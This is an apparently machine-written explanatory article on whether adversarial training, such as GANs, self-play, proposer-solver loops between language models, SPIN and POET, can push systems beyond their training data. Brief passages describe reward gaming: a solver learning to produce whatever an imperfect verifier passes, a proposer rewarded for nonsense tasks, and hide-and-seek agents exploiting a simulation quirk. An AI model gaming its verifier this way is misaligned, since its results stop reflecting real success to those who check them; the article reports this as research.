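# Whether adversarial training can keep improving a system beyond its training data

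## What adversarial training is, and what "beyond the training distribution" means

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two learners improve by working against each other. One network forges pictures while another tries to catch the forgeries, or a chess program plays against a copy of itself, or one language model writes problems for another to solve. Most machine learning has a fixed lesson: the system sees a stock of examples and adjusts until it reproduces their pattern. In adversarial training the lesson shifts as the learners do, since each one's progress makes the other's job harder. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some expect competing learners to end up reproducing the data they started from, some expect them to keep improving well past those data, and others think that the answer depends on what judges the players. (The same name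 also covers training a classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs, so that small changes stop fooling it, but that is a different subject and not the sense meant here.)

### Three set-ups

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to imitate a fixed set of real examples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and one of its test cases was a standard collection of handwritten digits. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. A second network, the discriminator, receives either a real digit or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling real digits from generated ones, and the generator for images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. Small adjustments to the two networks alternate. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the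 generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each side forcing the other to improve its methods.

The collection of real digits is the external signal, meaning information that the players cannot alter by training. Only the discriminator receives it, so everything the generator learns about digits comes through the discriminator's outputs. A later tutorial on GANs, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), describes the solution of the game as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. In the idealised case, the generator's images then follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

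Self-play trains a system against current or earlier versions of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, in which a single network chooses the moves for both White and Black. It starts from random play and has no human games to copy. Each game ends with a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, determined by the rules of chess. Training then adjusts the network to predict that result better and to favour the same moves as a look-ahead search. The rules provide an external signal because the network cannot change them.

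In the proposer-solver loop, one player sets problems and the other answers them. In an early version, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), an agent named Alice sets a task and an agent named Bob does it. Language models now fill both roles, and the proposer has several names, including challenger and questioner in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025).

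Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model as both proposer and solver. In one of their task types, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it, such as a function that reverses a list and drops repeats, and the list 3, 1, 3. Python runs the program and records the output, which the solver has to predict from the program and input. Apart from penalties for badly formatted text, the solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several tries. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the proposer gets nothing. Otherwise it gets one minus the success rate, so a task that the solver gets right in two tries out of eight earns the proposer 0.75. Without the zero for impossible tasks, the proposer could get the highest reward by writing nonsense. Zhao and colleagues describe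 the scheme as favouring moderate difficulty, though the formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right only once.

The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. In *Absolute Zero*, it is the Python interpreter, which is also the external signal. Some loops have no external signal. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats the solver's own most frequent answer as correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that an imperfect verifier is a weak point because the solver can learn to produce whatever passes, which then leads to poor choices of new problems.

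The external signals differ in how many cases they cover. A collection of digits is finite, whereas the rules of chess and a Python interpreter can be used to check any game or program.

### Four meanings of "beyond"

People use the phrase "beyond the training distribution" for at least four different achievements. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the examples came from. For handwritten digits, it covers everything the writers might have written, with common shapes more probable than odd ones. Its support is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. The empirical distribution covers only the digits in the collection and gives each one equal weight.

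The mildest way to go beyond the training data is to produce a new sample from the same distribution, such as a 7 that nobody in the collection wrote but that somebody might have written. Such a 7 lies outside the empirical distribution but well inside the training distribution. The opposite is memorisation, which means producing copies or near-copies of training examples. Looking for exact matches is a poor test for memorisation, because Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that a set of real samples and a set of generated ones share no member, with probability 1, however close the two underlying distributions are. They also argue that a discriminator which overfits a finite dataset pulls the generator towards the particular examples in it and away from the wider distribution, so adversarial training does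 not automatically produce even this mild kind of novelty.

Producing a new combination of known features is harder. Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues (2020), in *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations*, note that a person who has seen only a man smiling can still picture a smiling woman. They report that a standard image generator, the conditional variational autoencoder, cannot make this kind of leap, and they built an extension that could. Variety in the training data seems to matter a good deal. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes tests of GANs and autoencoders on images designed to differ in features such as shape, colour and number. According to a later review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a model memorises the combinations in its training set when there are few of them, such as 20, and produces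 new ones when there are more.

Other outputs are outside the support, meaning that the training distribution would never produce them. An example is a letter K drawn by a generator trained on digits. Strictly speaking, the smiling woman is also outside the support if the data came from a source that only ever shows men smiling, but her case is still worth distinguishing because every ingredient of her picture is in the data. Leaving the support is not a merit in itself, since random pixels do it too. In practice, GANs often fail to cover the whole support. Odena (2019), in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, cites experimental evidence that they cover less than their data do and give zero probability to substantial parts of a test set. When a generator's output shrinks to a few kinds of sample, researchers call it mode collapse.

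Finally, a system can perform better than whoever produced its data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this as earning a higher average reward, on a given distribution of test inputs, than the best single expert behind the data. Its test case, chess, shows how easily a system can go beyond its training distribution in one of the four senses but not in another.

Researchers trained networks to continue the written record of human games from the chess server Lichess. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None of them received the rules. Each network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely one. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 networks played at a rating of around 1500.

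The gain comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position 60 per cent of weak players find the right move and the rest make different blunders. A network that copies them faithfully blunders 40 per cent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move never blunders there. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting faithful copying alone never beats the best expert, since the copy performs at the experts' average. The 1500 network did not gain in this way. They suspect that its games were less varied, because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

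So the 1000 and 1300 networks outplay everyone they learned from by choosing the moves those people would most often choose. Their performance goes beyond their data, but their individual moves stay within its support. Their whole games mostly do not, because most positions after about the fifteenth move are new. A network can also leave the support by playing worse. It can output an illegal move, which no game on Lichess contains, and it loses the game if it fails five times in a row to produce a legal one. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

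A model can outdo its teachers in ways other than averaging out their errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the errors averaged out as they did in chess. A model can also gain when experts write mostly about what they know, because it then learns to follow the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on ciphers. The more interesting case is a question that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who somebody's mother is and another knows where that mother was born, a model that has learned from both may be able to put the facts together. Here the test questions lie entirely outside the support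 of the training questions, and the model does better by combining facts in a new way.

These models all learned by imitation, without an opponent, and still surpassed their sources. A score above the level of the data therefore does not by itself show that competition helped.

### Open-endedness, and gains that continue

All four meanings describe a system at one moment, but whether training can keep improving a system is a question about how it changes over time. The nearest formal concept is open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

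Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after watching only up to time t, and let E denote the expected value. Novelty requires that for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. In other words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be later artifacts that it should find harder to predict. Learnability requires that watching for longer reduces the expected error on any given artifact, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] for any artifact T and any times t < t′ < T.

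A program that prints the same digit forever fails on novelty, because an observer soon predicts it perfectly and no later copy is any harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues take the case of a television that shows random static. No two frames are alike, but the observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, and from then on the expected error stays level. Steady noise is therefore learnable, but it also fails on novelty. Noise fails on learnability only if someone keeps switching the television to new channels whose statistics are arbitrary. Each switch may surprise the observer, but a longer history does not reduce the error, because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

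Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien understands them at once and finds nothing new. The observer also chooses how to measure error, which determines which features of an artifact count as interesting. So two people could disagree about the same training run without either being wrong. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) lists Hughes and colleagues' definition among the formal accounts but still finds that no rigorous definition exists.

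The two conditions don't require later artifacts to be better than earlier ones, so open-endedness and steady improvement are separate properties. The first example Hughes and colleagues give, the Go program AlphaGo, has both. Its artifacts are successive versions of the player, and each new strategy can beat even a human who has studied the earlier ones. Their example of a system that isn't open-ended is a language model that learns from a fixed dataset, because an observer who can model that dataset will eventually stop being surprised.

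Improvement over a few rounds is weak evidence that a system will keep improving. A system keeps improving only if, however long training has run, some later version is better still. Hughes and colleagues include a time horizon in their definition of open-endedness. By that definition, AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, is open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. Gains can reverse much sooner in training loops between language models. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that proposer-solver methods tend to improve rapidly at first, then become unstable and collapse within a few iterations. In *R-Zero*, a small model's scores rose for three rounds before they fell, so comparing only the start with the third round would have missed the decline. Even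 a score that rises forever may gain little in total. If it closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling in every round, it never passes the ceiling.

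## The view that adversarial training stops at its data

The argument that adversarial training can't take a system beyond its data starts with a proof about the original GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if training goes perfectly, the generator ends up with exactly the distribution that the training examples came from. They presented this as a strength, since a GAN is supposed to imitate. But it also means that even perfect training would not take the generator beyond that distribution.

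### The proof

Let D(x) be the probability that the discriminator gives to x being real, and let G(z) be the sample that the generator makes from random numbers z. The two networks compete over a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is taken over real examples and the second over generated ones. V is high when the discriminator gives real examples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

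Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains to perfection. Write p_data(x) for the probability of x under the training distribution and p_g(x) for its probability under the generator. Each possible output x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and a discriminator of unlimited flexibility can take a separate value for every x. The contribution peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

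D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If real and generated samples arrive in equal numbers, D*(x) is simply the fraction of the x's that are real.

Putting D* back into V gives the generator's result against the best possible opponent:

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with a half-and-half mixture of the two. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the distributions are identical. Training the generator lowers V, so the best possible generator reaches zero divergence, where p_g = p_data. D* is then 1/2 everywhere, which means the discriminator does no better than chance. All outputs in the data get the same score, so the generator has nothing more to learn from the discriminator.

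The proof assumes networks that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change in the generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives the condition for convergence as updating both players in function space, which means changing their outputs directly rather than through the network weights. Real GANs learn from finite samples, sometimes never converge, and do not meet these conditions. This is only weak evidence against the ceiling, because training that breaks down could leave the generator almost anywhere, and nothing about the breakdown moves it towards something better than the data.

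### A better answer that the data lack

Suppose the data source produces outcome A 70 per cent of the time and outcome B 30 per cent of the time, while an untrained generator produces each half the time. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 and B a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. A is more likely to be judged real, so training shifts the generator towards A. If the generator comes to produce A more than 70 per cent of the time, B scores higher than A. Both scores are 0.5 when it produces A exactly 70 per cent of the time.

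Suppose the generator happens to produce a third outcome, C, a tenth of the time. C is better than A or B by any standard a person would care about, but it never occurs in the data, so D*(C) = 0/(0 + 0.1) = 0. Every C that reaches the discriminator came from the generator, so the discriminator can reject it with certainty. The table compares four generators.

| Generator's output | D*(A) | D*(B) | D*(C) | JSD from the data |
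|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.375 | – | 0.021 |
| A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | 0.538 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.037 |
| A always | 0.412 | 1 | – | 0.117 |

The generator that found C does worse on the game's objective than the one that produced A or B with equal probability. The penalty can be even larger in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), because this gives a stronger signal early in training and has the same end point. Under that objective, an output with a score of 0 gives the generator an infinite loss.

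A worthless fourth outcome would also score 0. The discriminator estimates where a sample came from, and the sample's quality matters only as a clue to its origin. The discriminator can identify an output that is too good for the source as surely as one that is too bad.

### The same argument for language models

A method closely related to the GAN applies this reasoning to language models. Developers usually adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning: they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. After a while, further passes over the same examples improve the model little. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed SPIN, which gets more out of the same examples by having the model compete with its previous version.

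The opponent is the model as it stood after the last round, and it writes an answer y′ to each prompt x. The main player is a new copy of the same model, which trains to tell y′ from the reference answer y in the dataset. SPIN has no separate discriminator network. The main player's verdict on an answer is how much more probable it makes that answer than the opponent does. With p_new for the main player and p_old for the opponent, the loss that training reduces is

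L = E[ℓ(λ log(p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x)) − λ log(p_new(y′|x)/p_old(y′|x)))], where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))

The loss falls when the new model raises the probability of the reference answers relative to that of the old model's answers. The constant λ controls how far each round can move the model, and larger values give smaller steps. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that this process has the same end point as a GAN, provided that some setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the data exactly. If the model's answers already follow the distribution of the reference answers, the current model minimises the loss and training stops. If they do not, some value of λ keeps training going. They also work out what an ideal round does:

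p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × (p_data(y|x)/p_old(y|x))^(1/λ)

For the generator that starts with A and B at 0.5 each, setting λ = 2 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.60, then 0.65, then 0.68. Each round closes about half of the remaining distance to 0.7. Because p_data(C) is zero, a single ideal round removes C altogether, whereas in the GAN example C only received a bad score.

The experiments used a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on a collection of dialogues called UltraChat200k. SPIN then trained it on 50,000 prompts from that collection. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which at the time combined six benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More supervised training on the same dialogues gained less than 1 per cent.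 From its second round onwards, SPIN also did better than a model trained on about 62,000 extra pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had chosen the better one.

So adversarial training can extract a good deal from its data that plain imitation misses. The gains also shrank, as the theory would suggest, from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and about one point in the last two together. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, and they suggest using a changing target to get past it. By their own account, the target data in their experiment, UltraChat, consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so the small model was learning to match the answers of another, presumably stronger, model rather than those of humans.

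### Did SPIN reach the ceiling?

Later experiments suggest that SPIN stalls well before the end point in the theorem, even though its shrinking gains look like that end point. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat examples. The average over ten benchmarks started at 48.42, peaked at 49.33 in the third round and fell to 48.57 by the fifth. Their alternative method, also named SPACE, reached 52.43 with the same amount of data and was still gaining 0.4 points in its last round. Any ceiling those data impose on the benchmark average is therefore at least three points above SPIN's best score.

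The SPACE paper attributes the problem to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between the rewards for reference and generated answers. If every generated answer were identical to its reference answer, the gap would be zero for any new model, so every model would count as optimal. But this requires word-for-word copies. If the two sets of answers only follow the same distribution, individual pairs still differ, and the loss is still minimized at the current model. More worryingly, the reward for reference answers fell during SPIN training, and the gap widened only because the reward for the model's own answers fell faster. The model was therefore becoming less likely to give the answers it was supposed to match. SPACE avoids this by scoring real and generated answers separately, much as a GAN discriminator does. Its two main theorems show that the model can reach the data distribution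 and will then stay there.

A second problem is that SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more probable since the last round, even if the answer is still improbable. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that a higher reward corresponded to a lower probability for nearly half of the samples. Their variant, T-SPIN, drops the comparison with the previous round's probabilities. It also adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the model before any self-play, so that training still has a contrast to learn from when the current answers are hard to distinguish from the references. Starting from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B that Chen and colleagues used, SPIN's score peaked at 41.14 and fell to 40.62, while T-SPIN reached 43.47. Supervised fine-tuning on four times as many examples reached 42.01. Most of the T-SPIN researchers also worked on SPACE,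 and both projects used small open models, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. Both teams list the fixed target as a remaining limitation.

The problem with outcome C also occurs in real training. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, object that SPIN treats everything the model writes as worse than the reference. A correct solution worded differently from the reference therefore loses probability along with the wrong ones. In the idealized theory, this should happen only to answers that the model gives more often than the data source would, but with a single reference answer per prompt, SPIN has no direct way to distinguish a correct alternative from an error.

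Their replacement, SGALM, runs something closer to the original GAN game inside one language model. The model is shown a few real examples and writes a new one. It is then asked whether an example, either real or generated, is real or fake, and the relative probability of those two words serves as D(x). Wu and colleagues report better results than supervised fine-tuning and earlier self-play methods on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. But in their analysis, the optimal discriminator is the same as in 2014, and the model converges to the data distribution. The optimal discriminator therefore still gives 0 to a correct solution if the data source would never have written it, though not merely because the wording is unusual.

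### From matching the data to outplaying the people behind it

These proofs are about distributions, but most people care about a limit on skill. To show that skill is limited too, the argument also needs the premise that a system whose outputs match the data cannot do better than whoever produced the data. Taken literally, the premise is correct, at least when all the experts face the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that a faithful copy then performs only at the experts' average. If 70 per cent of the answers in the data are A, the right answer, and the rest are B, a mistake, a model that matches the data perfectly is right 70 per cent of the time.

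The chess networks got past this limit because the researchers lowered the temperature after training. With the same change, the model in the example always answers A and is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if a player who always makes the most common choice would also beat that expert. So the premise fails for a model that has matched its data and then has its temperature lowered in this way.

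This supports the hope for adversarial training less than it may seem to, because the improvement comes from how people use the finished model, and further rounds of the game would undo it. A generator that always produced A would do badly in the GAN game, as the last line of the table shows. B would become a certain sign of a real sample, with a score of 1, so training would push the generator back towards producing B 30 per cent of the time.

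In chess, the averaging helps most in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took the network that had seen only players rated up to 1000 and used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to compare its moves at a temperature near zero with its moves at the normal setting. At the lower temperature, the network's estimated chance of winning rose from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent on average, and it chose Stockfish's first choice 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. The chance of winning changed little in most positions but rose by more than 5 points in some. That is what one would expect if the averaging mostly removes blunders that only a few players would make, since a single blunder can decide a game.

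Variety in the data matters for the same reason. In positions common enough to compare, choices were most varied among players rated up to 1000, less varied among those rated up to 1300, and least varied among those rated up to 1500. This supports the explanation that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because their errors were too alike to cancel out. But the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

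The gain from averaging is also bounded. At temperature zero, the model already makes the most common choice everywhere, so the temperature can't be lowered further. Repeating the process doesn't help, because a player who always chooses A produces games that contain only A, and a student trained on them has no disagreement to average out. Averaging can also make the model worse. If only 30 per cent of the experts know the right answer and the rest share the same misconception, a faithful copy is right 30 per cent of the time, while a copy at temperature zero is never right. Nor can lowering the temperature produce C, because nobody played it.

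Models can sometimes go further by combining facts from different experts, for example to answer where somebody's mother was born. Abreu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2, an open model with one billion parameters. After learning the format from 80,000 two-step examples that lay within a single expert's knowledge, the model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that spanned two experts. A baseline that guessed from how often words occurred together scored 20 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it passed 60 per cent.

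The proofs about SPIN and GANs do not rule out this kind of success, because they determine what the model does only on prompts like those in its data. The answers in Abreu and colleagues' test were also absent from the training data, which makes them more like C than anything the chess networks played. But each answer follows from two facts that the data did contain, so no new answers remain once the model has made all the combinations. The results kept improving with more practice examples, but the experts' knowledge yielded only 80,000. Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover the discovery of new skills.

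## The view that competition can keep producing improvement

The more optimistic view is modeled on evolution. When predators get faster, the slower prey die out, and the faster prey that remain put pressure on the predators in turn. Neither species has a fixed standard to meet, so the pressure to improve never has to stop. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) argued in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* that neural networks trained against each other can behave similarly, and GANs were one of their main examples.

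### GANs as competing species

Proponents of this view argue that the discriminator learns to detect whatever the generator still gets wrong. Suppose the generator draws faces with mismatched ears. The discriminator learns to use the ears as a clue, the generator corrects them, and the discriminator then has to rely on another fault. The faults don't have to be in particular pixels, because a deep network can detect more abstract features. A GAN can therefore learn what makes a picture look like a photograph without reproducing any particular photograph.

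Simulations of evolution often produce a few interesting organisms and then nothing new. Guttenberg and colleagues discuss three barriers that cause this and argue that neural networks can overcome them.

One barrier is the loss of diversity. If every member of a population improves towards the same optimum, they all end up alike. A system that can hold only one kind of behaviour also keeps no record of those it gave up, so it may drift back to them instead of finding something new. In practice, GANs are prone to losing diversity, a failure called mode collapse, even though the generator is meant to cover the whole range of the data. Guttenberg and colleagues point to a remedy called the unrolled GAN, which trains the generator against the discriminator as it would be after further training. A generator that draws only one convincing face might fool the current discriminator, but a discriminator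 with time to adapt would learn to reject that face, so the generator does better by drawing many.

Complexity can also level off. On a fixed task, each refinement brings a smaller benefit than the last, until even a slight pressure towards simplicity outweighs it. Competition can keep the benefit from shrinking, because the benefit then depends on the rivals. A plant gains light by outgrowing its neighbours, however tall they already are. But complexity also has drawbacks. For example, a longer genome has more places where a harmful mutation can occur.

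Guttenberg and colleagues argue that neural networks seem to escape this kind of limit. They cite image-recognition experiments in which performance kept rising as the training set grew from 10 million to 300 million pictures, as long as the network was large enough. This is good evidence that networks can absorb a great deal of complexity, but they acknowledge that all of that complexity came from the data. Their best evidence that networks can generate complexity themselves is self-play in Go, where programs discovered strategies nobody had given them.

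The hardest barrier is that a system may keep producing new things, but only of the same kind. Guttenberg and colleagues point out that an agent trained on the strategy game StarCraft cannot decide to take up knitting. Life on Earth has repeatedly escaped such limits, for example when single cells joined to form larger organisms. Networks might do something comparable by choosing which other networks to exchange information with, or by changing their own learning rules. Guttenberg and colleagues offer these as suggestions for research, and say they can't yet answer what a series of such transitions would require.

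### A target that stands still

The main objection is that competition in a GAN can produce improvement only up to a limit. Prey can keep getting faster, but the real images in a GAN's training set never change. Guttenberg and colleagues concede that generative models have "effectively bounded diversity" because their objective is to match a fixed distribution, although they say the bound may be high if the data come from the natural world.

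They also note that GAN training may circle around the equilibrium without settling there, but that isn't progress beyond the data either.

The objection seems decisive against the claim that a standard GAN can keep improving past its data. It also applies to SPIN, whose reference answers are fixed, but not to systems whose players have no examples to match. Guttenberg and colleagues suggest moving in this direction by training generative models on each other's outputs, under some set of rules, instead of on real-world data. In the stronger version of the view, the opponent sets the task, so the task gets harder as the opponent improves.

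### Alice and Bob

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* describes a simple case. Alice and Bob are separate controllers that take turns operating the same body, such as a figure in a maze. Alice goes first, and might walk to a switch, open a door and then signal that her turn is over. In one version of the game, the maze then resets and Bob has to reach the same result. In another, he has to undo what she did. Because Alice sets each task by doing it, every task in the first version is possible. The second version needs an environment where actions are reversible, or nearly so.

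If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25, she gets 15. If he fails, 70 steps remain and she gets 60. A longer task that took her 30 steps and that he also failed would earn her only 20, because 50 steps remain. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't do. Once he learns it, she earns little from it and has to look for another.

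Alice's tasks did get harder in a maze with a light switch, a door and a switch to open it. At first her tasks involved no objects, then one, and later two and three. When the researchers made Alice move at random instead, she never used more than one object.

The paper also describes the game's equilibrium, at least for a simple environment with finitely many states and deterministic actions. Suppose that Bob doesn't take the quickest route from one state to another. If Alice sets that task, Bob can do better by learning the quickest route. If she doesn't set it, she can do better by setting it and taking the quickest route herself. Either way, one of them can still gain, so at equilibrium Bob must know the quickest route between every pair of states, and Alice earns nothing.

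So this game also has an end point, mastery of the environment, which may be far beyond anything in a set of human examples. Real networks may stop well short of it. When Alice and Bob controlled a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. Her reward encourages her to find the single hardest task rather than a variety of tasks. The researchers suggest training several Alices to behave differently from one another.

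### Hide-and-seek

In many games, nobody has to set tasks, because each side's strategy is a problem for the other side to solve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tested this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so nothing directly encouraged the agents to use the objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

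At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using a ramp. Just 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to defend against this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because an agent in the simulation could move itself without touching the ground, and any box it held moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

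The hide-and-seek results are strong evidence that competition can produce skills that nobody demonstrated or asked for, but weaker evidence that the process continues. The seekers' second breakthrough took about 270 million episodes after the hiders' previous defence, compared with 75 million for the first. Baker and colleagues doubt that this environment will produce a seventh strategy, and call its strategy space "inherently bounded". When they randomised the layout less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for simpler tactics such as carrying a box as a shield.

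### Changing the environment as well

Wang, Lehman and colleagues argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) that competition at a fixed task will always have limits of this kind. They write that competition at Go won't produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics, no matter how long the two players compete. Their algorithm, POET, therefore creates new environments while training agents to cope with them.

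They tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses. POET starts with flat ground and a walker whose network has random weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses on which the walker already does well, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it has seen.
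2. It trains each walker on its own course by trying small random changes to the network and moving towards those that score better.
3. It tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces any walker that a newcomer outperforms.

POET is only loosely adversarial, since no player gains when a walker falls. Its filter on new courses keeps the tasks slightly beyond the learner's current ability, as Alice's reward does in the earlier game.

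The resulting courses were hard to learn directly. To solve a course, a walker had to reach the end and score at least 230. On three courses that POET had created and solved, walkers trained from scratch with the same method had best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. They learned to stop before the obstacles because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more conventional approach, training a walker on a series of gradually harder courses that led up to a chosen one. With as much training as POET had used, this often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the other two. The comparison somewhat favours POET because it included only courses that POET had already solved, and so left out any that the conventional approach could solve but POET never reached. Still, the result supports the idea that the best route to a difficult skill may be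 one that nobody would have planned.

### What the view has to assume

Improvement can continue only while useful tasks remain, and all three of these experiments have a limited supply. Bob can eventually learn every route, the hiders and seekers have a limited number of objects to use, and POET's courses have a maximum gap width and stump height. Wang and colleagues say that POET can eventually "max out" the difficulty, and that the walker's fixed body limits which obstacles it can cross. Hughes and colleagues give a similar explanation for why novelty levelled off in AdA, the agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They say that the range of tasks was not rich enough and the network was not large enough.

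Supporters can reply that these limits come from small test environments and that a richer one would keep the process going longer. That is plausible, but the experiments don't show that any environment is rich enough to keep it going indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues propose using large models trained on human data to invent variations on existing tasks and judge which are interesting. This might greatly increase the supply of tasks, but the process would then depend on human data again.

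It is also hard to tell whether progress has stopped. Baker and colleagues point out that the players' rewards may look the same whether both sides are improving or both are stuck. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version of the algorithm, lists the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress as one reason the original algorithm's potential was hard to establish.

Skill against the opponent also has to be useful for other tasks, and the evidence that it is useful is mixed. Practice with Alice helped Bob learn to produce soldiers in a version of StarCraft without enemies, and Bob ended up ahead of an agent that got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With the swimming worm, practice made learning faster, but the final score was about the same as one rival method's. In these comparisons, the researchers counted only the episodes spent on the final task, not the practice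 episodes.

The practice also has to resemble the final task. In the maze, the final task required Bob to turn on a light to find his way. When practice usually started with the light on, the version in which he undid Alice's actions worked well, because he often had to turn the light back on. The version in which he repeated her actions did poorly.

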